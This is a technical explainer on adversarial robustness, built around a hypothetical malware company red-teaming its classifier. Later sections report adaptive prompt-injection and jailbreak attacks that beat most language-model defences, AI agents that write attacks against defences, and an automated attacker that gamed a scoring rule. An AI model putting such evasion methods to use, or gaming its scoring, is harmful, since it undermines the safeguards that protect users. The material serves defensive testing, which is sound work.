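Training with a single attack step needs about two gradient passes per update instead of eleven. It can work well, and RobustBench lists two such models at 43.93% and 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' original PGD model. But single-step training can collapse without warning, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. The model still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the collapse did not show in the training loss. When Pan repeated the run with more frequent measurements, most of the fall happened within 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose.

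The one-step attack had stopped finding harmful changes. Before the collapse, it moved images in nearly the same direction as a stronger attack, with a similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. Afterwards the similarity was zero, so the model was in effect training on harmless noise. A three-step attack also gave a misleading robust accuracy of 86%, even though the ten-step attack could fool the model almost every time.

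Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. After each epoch, the program tests the model with a ten-step attack on held-out images. If robust accuracy has fallen too far below its best value, the program replaces the weights with the running average and continues training. On CIFAR-10, Pan's training method collapsed in half of its runs without this check and in none with it. The runs with the check reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the method slightly outperformed multi-step training with about half the computation.

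The reset doesn't fix plain single-step training, because the average drifts there too. It worked with Pan's modified loss, which discourages the model from producing different outputs for an image and its altered copy. The detailed measurements also come from a small network, ResNet-18. But the malware company can run the test after each epoch with any training method, as long as the test attack is much stronger than the training attack.

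### Overfitting and synthetic data

Multi-step training can overfit too, though more gradually. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Many teams therefore test the model under attack on held-out images during training and keep the version that did best, even if it isn't the last.

Adding training data helps even more. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generative model. With real images alone, it reached 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack and 77.2% clean accuracy. When 90% of the images were synthetic, robust accuracy was 73.8% and clean accuracy was 94.4%. The generator supplied 50 million images, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000, so variety probably contributes as much to the gain as any other factor.

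Bartoldson and colleagues trained models on synthetic images from seven versions of their generators and found that better images led to lower loss for the same amount of computation. They also found that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for the amount of computation available. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data, beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. A smaller network also runs faster, which is useful in a product that has to scan files on a customer's laptop.

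*Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) raises the question of whether synthetic images that closely resemble the test images give a model an unfair advantage. If they do, the benchmark overstates how robust the model is on other images.

Working programs are harder to generate than pictures. The malware company can instead collect more real files, as long as they pass the checks against poisoning, and make many altered versions of each malicious one.

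### Training with several models

The term "ensemble adversarial training" has two meanings. It originally meant training one model partly on adversarial examples made for other, fixed models. This method is relevant to the outsider in the malware case, who prepares files against a surrogate model and hopes they also fool the deployed one.

In more recent work, adversarial training often means training several models together and averaging their answers. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to images on which the other models disagreed, since these lie close to the group's decision boundary. With one setting, their ensemble reached 85.74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.70% to 47.71% for six earlier ensemble methods.

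RobustBench lists a single ResNet-18, trained without extra data, at 52.48%. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differ, but it gives the company little reason to pay for several models before it has trained one well. Some researchers claim that a randomised ensemble, which picks one model at random to answer each query, does better than adversarial training. That claim needs to be tested separately.

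### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack or a stronger attack. The last result comes from Wu and colleagues' paper, and the others come from RobustBench.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
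| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Large vision transformer, trained for longer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 74.97% appears to be the highest published figure. Much of the gain since 2019 came from more data and computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that this can continue for long. They fitted curves to the results of more than 200 training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about where their human volunteers' accuracy did. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

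On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% robust accuracy. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, with a model of a billion parameters trained on more than a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%, apparently the highest so far. The half-point lead means little, because the usual ImageNet test has only 5,000 images and its results are uncertain by about 1.3 points either way. RobustBench includes neither result. According to Bunzel, its ImageNet record is 62.12% and its newest entries date from 2024.

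Some leaderboard figures have also fallen after publication. A method called MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The figure for an older defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack is the same for every model, so it gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, and an attack designed for a particular defence may lower the figure further.

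A robust accuracy of 75% is much better than zero, but it may not stop an attacker who needs only one file to get through. Suppose a malware classifier were equally robust and an attacker had ten different malicious files. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one file getting past the classifier would be 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%.

### Attacks the model never trained on

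Limiting the change to each colour value is only one way to set a budget, known as an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ₂ limit applies to the overall size of the change, measured like a distance in space, and an ℓ₁ limit applies to the sum of all the individual changes. Wang and colleagues trained their large model only against ℓ∞ attacks and tested it against all three:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9% |
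| ℓ∞ attack, limit 4/255 | 71.0% |
| ℓ₂ attack, limit 2 | 70.4% |
| ℓ₁ attack, limit 75 | 46.7% |

Wang and colleagues' model kept nearly all of its protection against ℓ₂ attacks but lost a good deal of it against ℓ₁ attacks. The size limits on the attacks may explain the difference. An ℓ₂ change of 2, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by only about 1.3/255, well within the range the model was trained on. An ℓ₁ limit of 75 lets an attacker switch 75 colour values from zero to the maximum and leave the rest alone, and the training included nothing like that.

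Earlier models trained against ℓ∞ attacks did worse on both tests, by 14.2 and 12.9 points, so scale seems to help with unfamiliar attacks too. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, got a similar benefit from small changes to the architecture, mainly in the layers that first process the image. But *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, reports that using several kinds of limit exposes hidden worst-case failures. A single robust accuracy can therefore overstate a model's security if the attacker can choose another kind of change.

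Malware authors can alter a program in many ways. A classifier that has learned to ignore added text may still fail when someone compresses the program or hides its function calls, so the company has to train on each kind of alteration it expects.

### Altered feature vectors or altered files

Applying PGD directly to a malware classifier's features is fast, but it produces a list of numbers, not a file. As *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains, feature extraction usually can't be reversed, so there may be no program with those features. Even if such a program exists, it may not work.

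The two-feature model from earlier shows what can go wrong. Lowering *x*₁ would remove function calls the ransomware needs, so suppose the attacker can only add harmless text.

| Change to the malicious file | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Malicious |
| PGD changes both features by 0.3 | −0.1 | Benign, but no such file works |
| Attacker adds 0.3 of harmless text | 0.8 | Malicious |
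| Attacker adds 0.6 of harmless text | −0.4 | Benign, and the file works |

Training on feature vectors altered with ε = 0.3 would prepare the model for a file that can't exist. This could lower accuracy on clean files for no benefit. It would also fail to prepare the model for the real attack, which needs a larger change to one feature and none to the other.

Real alterations also have side effects. Adding text makes the file larger, and file size may also be a feature. If each unit of text raised the size feature by half a unit, and that feature had a weight of 1, the text would lower the score by 3.5 per unit instead of 4. Adding 0.6 units would then leave a score of −0.1, barely enough to get past the model.

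*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls these by-products side-effect features and lists four conditions for a realistic alteration. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do the same thing, the change must survive any clean-up before classification, and the file must look plausible. Earlier research had paid little attention to these conditions. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the preceding six years, roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those altered only feature vectors. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019), for example, compared attacks and defences on binary features, which record whether a program has a certain property.

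The alternative is to alter real files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which alterations work best. The company could start more simply by listing alterations that leave a program working, such as adding text or unused sections, and trying combinations on each malicious file until the model's score drops. It would then run the altered file in isolation to check that it still does damage, add it to the training data as malicious, retrain the model and repeat the process.

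This takes much more work than PGD. With 10,000 malicious files and 50 attempts per file, the company has to extract features 500,000 times. At a tenth of a second each, that takes about 14 hours on one processor core. Running each of the 10,000 final files for two minutes takes another 333 hours on one machine, or a little over three hours on 100 machines. The company has to repeat all of this for every round of training.

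A compromise that takes less work is to keep PGD but restrict it to changes that a real file could have. The program can hold *x*₁ fixed, allow *x*₂ only to rise, and increase the file size to match. The company can do most of its training this way and use real altered files for the final rounds and for testing. The restrictions are only as accurate as the company's knowledge of how its features depend on one another, which the real files will help to check.

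Benign training files need the same alterations as malicious ones. If only malicious training files contain added text, the model may learn that added text is a sign of malware, and will then flag legitimate installers that contain large text files. The company should also leave one kind of alteration out of training and use it only for testing. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model has become generally harder to fool or has just learned to recognise the company's own tools.

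### Language-model classifiers and safety filters

The company may also use a language model to classify suspicious scripts, and AI companies use similar classifiers to block harmful requests to their chatbots. As with malware, developers can either alter the model's numerical inputs or rewrite real examples and train on the results. PGD can alter a text's embeddings, but the resulting numbers may not correspond to any actual text. Anthropic used rewritten examples for the Constitutional Classifiers it introduced in 2025. The training data included requests rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

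Rewriting a script is fairly easy to automate, since the company can rename variables, split up strings and insert comments without changing what the script does. Ordinary language is harder because there is no simple test of whether a reworded request still means the same thing, and no ε that covers every rewording. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that some researchers doubt whether large general-purpose models can be made robust in this way, given how much computation even CIFAR-10 requires. A filter's task is easier because it only has to recognise certain kinds of content, but attackers may still find a style that was missing from its training data.

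### Proofs instead of tests

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's prediction on a given input, but it usually lowers accuracy. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model of this kind, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 32.64%, just above the proven minimum.

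Randomised smoothing is a certified method that works with large networks. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the model chooses most often. If the model chooses that class with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, no change with an ℓ₂ size below

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.32. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the input harder to classify. Estimating *p* reliably can take thousands of noisy copies per input, and the guarantee covers only small ℓ₂ changes, which malware authors have no reason to respect.

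A simpler guarantee suits malware detection better. If the company forbids negative weights, adding things to a file can never lower its score. In the two-feature model, this means setting the weight of −4 to zero. The attack in the PDF experiment could only add keywords, so it would then have failed. The same guarantee holds for neural networks whose score never falls when a feature rises. Such a model can't use signs of harmlessness to clear a benign file, which will probably mean more false alarms or a higher threshold. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who can remove or hide the suspicious features.

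## Testing defences with simulated attacks

Most defences have no proof that they work, so the malware company has to attack its own classifier before someone else does. This practice, which security staff call red teaming, can reveal that a defence fails but cannot prove that it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that succeeds, while the defender has to show that none can.

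### From threat model to retest

The company can organise a test in six steps:

1. It writes down the threat model, with a number for every limit on the attacker.
2. It runs standard attacks, which find gross weaknesses cheaply and allow comparison with other models.
3. It designs an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence it has to beat.
4. It records how success grows with the attacker's effort, measured in queries, computing time or days of expert work.
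5. It repairs the weaknesses it has found.
6. It tests the repaired model with attacks that the repair team has not seen, and lets the attackers study the repair.

The third step takes the most skill. Without it, the company may mistake a weak attack for a good defence, because either can produce high robust accuracy. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports an example from a system that answers questions using retrieved documents. Planted documents produced the attacker's false answer to 79% of the questions, and a filter cut this to 1%. But the filter relied on one feature of the known attack, and it blocked none of 500 planted documents that lacked this feature.

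### Gradient masking

A defence can also accidentally stop a test from finding weaknesses. Suppose the company rounds every feature to a whole number before computing the two-feature score from earlier, 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂. A tiny change to a feature now usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero, a gradient attack such as PGD never changes the input, and the model appears perfectly robust.

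The attacker can still take the malicious file with features (2, 1) and add 0.6 of harmless text. The second feature becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2, and the score falls from 2 to −2. Without rounding, it would have fallen only to −0.4. Rounding therefore fails to stop this attack and makes the model more confident in the wrong verdict.

This is gradient masking, where the defence hides the direction an attack should move in but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues get round it by computing the score with the real model but calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. They used this on a defence that turned each colour value into a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Their attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they list for adversarial training alone. The combined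 model was trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

They list five signs of masking:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | Extra steps should make an attack stronger |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | An attacker who can change everything can submit an input from another class |
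| Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | The gradient should make the search easier |
| A larger budget doesn't raise success | Every change that was allowed before is still allowed |

The third sign can mislead the malware company. A model without negative weights resists any amount of added content, so an attack that can only add content may never reach 100% success, even though nothing is masked. The company should run this check with an attack that can change feature vectors without restriction.

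A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

### Averaging over random choices

Some defences add noise to the input or switch off neurons at random. Each gradient then depends on a random draw *r* that won't be repeated when the model next sees the input. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over *n* draws:

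∇<sub>*x*</sub> E<sub>*r*</sub>[ *L*(*f*<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*), *y*) ] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub></sub>(*x*), *y*).

If the part of the gradient common to all draws has size 1 and the random part typically has size 3, the gradient from a single draw is mostly noise. Averaging 100 draws shrinks the random part to about 0.3, so the attack can follow the common part.

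Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws of the defence. Using ten draws per step, they reduced the accuracy of a defence that switched off neurons at random to 0%, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though an attack counted only if it fooled the model in ten out of ten trials. Averaging gradients can still miss weaknesses in a randomised ensemble, so researchers later designed an attack called ARC for such ensembles.

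### AutoAttack as a minimum

Results also depend on an attack's settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and designers have little incentive to tune attacks on their own defences well. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to make tests more reliable. AutoAttack has fixed settings and combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists: two improved versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so helps to expose masking. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and *Auto-ART* cites drops in robust accuracy of more than ten points.

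A defence that passes AutoAttack still needs testing against an adaptive attack. The malware company needs altered files that still work, so it can build its own equivalent of AutoAttack, using a fixed set of file alterations that it tests against every new version of the model. At least one of these attacks should use only the model's answers.

### Defences that failed under stronger tests

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claimed robustness held up.

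Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all 13 defences they examined. They had chosen these defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general.

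Many of the designers had reused an attack made for an older defence, or tried to maximise a quantity that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose the malware company flags a file if any of three models classifies it as malicious. An attack that lowers the average score may greatly reduce two models' scores and leave the third unchanged, so the company still flags the file. Targeting whichever model has the highest score would work better. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but the team had to tailor each attack to its defence by hand.

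In the largest recent test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Attackers' reported success rates had been near zero for most of the defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Against one defence, a model trained to resist known injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

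The table gives results for seven defences on two underlying models. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is a search in which a language model rewrites the text based on the defended system's responses.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
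| Repeating the user's request | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| Running the model twice and comparing its actions (MELON) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

In a test using only the fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini would have had a perfect score even without a defence. Some defences did reduce the adaptive attack's success on that model, but each figure comes from about 80 cases with one search per case, and the team expects the difference to disappear with a larger search budget. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

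Tests published in 2026 gave more mixed results. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates adaptive attacks automatically, but on three of five undefended models they succeeded less often than fixed attacks. Their low success rates against defended models may therefore be weak evidence that the defences work. *Trident* (2026) avoids this problem by first testing its attack on an unprotected agent, where an automated search succeeded in 80.0% of runs. Against the Trident defence, the search succeeded in 6.3% of runs, about the same as the strongest fixed attack (6.7%). This is better evidence than most defences have, but it comes from the defence's own designers, and no independent team has yet run a comparable attack.

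### How hard the attacker had to work

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. In Nasr and colleagues' test, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and model, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows its attacker ten rounds per web page. The tasks differ, but a defence that withstands ten rounds might still fail if the attacker had fifty.

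Athalye and colleagues object to limiting an attacker's computing power, since needing ten seconds for an attack instead of one is no real obstacle. Evtimov and colleagues, however, want defenders to make an attack take disproportionately more resources than the defence. The malware company can satisfy both by tying each limit to something it controls. It can report an outsider's success after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, because the serving interface enforces a limit. When simulating a criminal who has the product, it should continue until more attempts stop helping.

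The attack success rate also depends on what the company divides by. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, divides successful attacks by all the chats that participants started. This works for ranking models but understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success.

### Public contests with malware classifiers

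The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition shows how much these measures can differ. In 2021, contestants submitted malware classifiers and then had six weeks to attack them, according to MRG Effitas (2021), one of the competition's supporters. Each classifier had to keep its false positive rate below 1% on a hidden set of benign files. Attackers received 50 malicious files and could change them in any way that did not alter their behaviour when the organisers ran them in a sandbox.

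CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best of the six qualifying classifiers were evaded by less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. But the top contestants each got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past all six classifiers, a success rate of at least 50% per file. The winner made 196 of a possible 300 evasions, using 600 queries.

Kaspersky, a security company that took part in the contest, first altered its malware using gradients from a surrogate model. The altered files fooled only one of the six classifiers, a poor one that almost any change could confuse. The team then worked out which parts of a file the classifiers relied on and made the malware resemble a clean program. This earned about 180 points, enough for second place, before the sandbox check. The check found that many of the files no longer behaved correctly, and the team finished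 sixth.

Kaspersky also tested the classifiers on ordinary programs such as Notepad and 7-Zip. The classifier that won the defenders' prize flagged most of these programs as malicious. It had met the 1% false-positive limit on the organisers' benign files, which apparently didn't represent ordinary software well. Some of its resistance to attack may have come from flagging too much.

A year earlier, the organisers had first announced the wrong winner. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that for the last five days, a faulty sandbox check accepted files that crashed. The real winners, a Brazilian university team, reached the maximum score against all three classifiers, including the winning defence, which *Against All Odds* (2020) describes as a combination of several different models and a check that remembers earlier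 queries.

A 2025 contest for Android malware detectors, organised by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, used fixed attack programs instead of human attackers. It had separate tracks for altered feature vectors, altered apps and the natural change of malware over time. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the gold-medal entry. In the feature track, the simulated attacker knew the features, saw confidence scores and had unlimited queries, but could change only a set number of features. DeepTrust beat the next-best entry by up to 266% while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of benign apps. This margin is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to about 37%. The contest compared entries fairly by using identical attacks, but nobody attacked DeepTrust with a method designed for it.

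### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each combination and the program had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two scored lower than the program.

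Programs are catching up with human attackers at breaking defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *AutoAdvExBench* that an AI agent could break 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read a defence's code and wrote attacks to suit it, raising attack success by up to 50–60% on three recent defences. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent wrote new attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones.

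The malware company can use programs to try thousands of alterations on every release, and hire people to look for flaws that the programs don't search for. It should tell the people how the defence works and design the programs around it. The company should also check any successes by hand, because a program that optimises a score may raise it without achieving a real attack. Nasr and colleagues saw this when their attacker exploited a scoring rule by repeating the same string many times.

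### What real attackers do

Much less is known about attackers outside the laboratory. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, whose phishing study found cropped and blurred images, could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed allegedly real-world cases, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack those systems.

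This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A company may never notice a successful evasion, and if it does, it sees only the altered file, not how it was made. Attacks that use gradients may also become more common now that an AI agent can write the code for people who couldn't write it themselves. Still, the known cases suggest that the malware company should test simple attacks before it pays for anything more elaborate. These include the tricks already common among malware authors and the method in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which models an attacker without gradients as someone who makes random changes and keeps the best result.

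### Repairing and testing again

A repair often blocks little beyond the exact attack that exposed the problem, and it may not block even that. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) followed 12,531 breaches among players who attacked one another's language-model defences. After the victim changed the defence, the same text that had broken it still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%.

Attackers can also study a repair to find a way around it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders who were fixing software flaws, and the attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the fix stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the fix and got around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions and involved ordinary software, so the 98% win rate doesn't predict how often attacks on classifiers would succeed.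 But the malware company's customers receive every update, and criminals among them can compare the new model with the old one.

The company should therefore set some of its attacks aside before the repair begins. In the Trident test, the search used 30 cases and the designers held back another 60. For malware, the company should keep the kind of alteration it left out of adversarial training out of the repair too. After the repair, it should run the adaptive attack again from the beginning. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did this with a guard for AI agents and found very uneven protection. The attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for one kind of risk, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for another.

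### What a test report needs

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims that others can test, such as a stated accuracy under a stated budget against an attacker with full access. An outsider who wants to judge a malware classifier needs to know:

- the exact version tested, including the threshold, and what the attackers knew about it
- every attack tried, with its settings and number of queries, including the ones that failed
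- how often the same attacks beat an undefended model
- the share of files for which at least one attack succeeded, since averages for each attack can hide this
- how the testers confirmed that altered malware still worked
- the false positive rate and the source of the benign files
- who ran the test and who paid for it

Comparing defences requires attacks optimised separately against each one. *RATION* (2026) optimised attacks against its own defence and replayed them on others, and acknowledges that this may understate how vulnerable the others are.

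Regulators may eventually read such reports too. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to withstand attempts to manipulate them. These duties were postponed to December 2027 and probably won't cover a malware classifier.

The report should also give the number of trials. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 trials without a success. The same rule applies to false alarms, so to support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, the company needs to test about 30,000 benign files without a false alarm.

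If some trials succeed, the margin of error is about

±1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate. Trident's 6.3% comes from 270 runs, which gives a margin of 2.9 points, and the gap between 6.3% and 6.7% is about one run. Since these were three runs each of 90 cases, the real margin is probably wider. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 20% to 15%, the company would need to test about 900 files on each model. A thousand variants of one ransomware program don't count as a thousand files. And the margin covers only the attacks in the test, because no number of trials can account for a method that nobody tried.

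A classifier whose answers vary randomly must also be tested repeatedly on each file. If an altered file gets through one time in five, the defence will usually succeed in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the file ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once.

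## Choosing a model at random for each query

With a randomised ensemble, the malware company would train several classifiers and pick one at random for each file. An attacker might know every model and how often the company uses it, but not which one will classify the file. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether this makes a classifier harder to fool.

### Two models that no single change can fool

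Suppose models A and B each give a malicious file a score and flag it if the score is positive. Adding text from video games lowers only A's score, and adding text from office programs lowers only B's. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of each kind of text, the scores are

A = 1 − *x*₁ and B = 1 − *x*₂.

Suppose also that the attacker's perturbation budget limits the ℓ₂ size of the change to 1.2. Adding 1.2 units of game text gets the file past A, and adding 1.2 units of office text gets it past B. Getting past both takes more than one unit of each, so the size of the change must exceed √2, or about 1.41, which is over the budget.

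If the company always uses A, or always uses B, an attacker who knows this succeeds every time. If it picks one of the two with equal probability for each query, any permitted change fools at most one of them, so the attacker succeeds at most half the time. Game theorists call this matching pennies, a game in which a player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while a player who tosses the coin loses only half.

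The gain disappears if the attacker can fool both models with one change. A real malware author isn't limited to a budget of 1.2 and would add both kinds of text. For malware, a random choice helps only if the changes conflict, for example if fooling A requires a small file and fooling B requires a large one.

The company may also do better without choosing at random. Suppose it adds a third model, and any permitted change still fools at most one of the three. A random choice gives the right answer two thirds of the time, but a majority vote gives it every time because two models are always right. Even with only A and B, the company could flag a file if either model flags it. That would stop every permitted change, but it would also produce both models' false alarms.

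### The case for a random choice

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) make the best-known argument for randomised ensembles in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They describe a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter each input. They prove that if neither side randomises, the game never settles, because once the defender has retrained against the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

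Their second theorem starts with any fixed classifier *h*₁. The defender works out the best attack on *h*₁ and finds the classifier *h*₂ that does best against that attack. A mixture that uses *h*₁ most of the time and *h*₂ occasionally then does better in the worst case than *h*₁ alone.

In a small example with points on a plane, an attacker could succeed on eight points against an ordinary classifier and on seven after adversarial training. Against the mixture, two of the original eight attacks still always worked and the other six worked half the time. The mixture also made three new attacks possible, which worked half the time. The attacker therefore averaged 6.5 successes (2 + 3 + 1.5).

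The theorem assumes that there are only two classes, that the attacker doesn't randomise, and that the attacker incurs a penalty for altering inputs. It doesn't quantify how much better the mixture is, and the difference could be tiny.

Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). They trained one model adversarially, altered the training images to fool it, and trained a second model in the ordinary way on the altered images. The ensemble used the first model for 80% of queries and the second for 20%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the ensemble reached 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 80% compared with 83%.

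The team adapted its attack to the defence by running PGD for 100 steps on the average loss of the two models, weighted by how often the ensemble used each. With only two models and known probabilities, it could calculate this average exactly instead of estimating it from random draws, as expectation over transformation does.

### Why the averaged attack was too weak

A high average loss doesn't necessarily mean that any model is wrong. In the example with models A and B, the common logistic loss ln(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) gives these results:

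| Text added (game, office) | Score of A | Score of B | Average loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | None |
| (1.2, 0) | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | A |
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | None |

An attack that maximises the average loss adds equal amounts of both kinds of text and fools neither model. A tester using this attack would report 100% robust accuracy, although a simpler attack succeeds half the time.

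Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found this flaw and proved that PGD on the average loss can miss harmful changes even when all the models are linear. PGD in effect attacks a blend of the models, and the service may never use that blend. Searching more thoroughly for the highest average loss doesn't help. When they added random starting points and ten restarts, the ensemble's apparent robust accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.95%.

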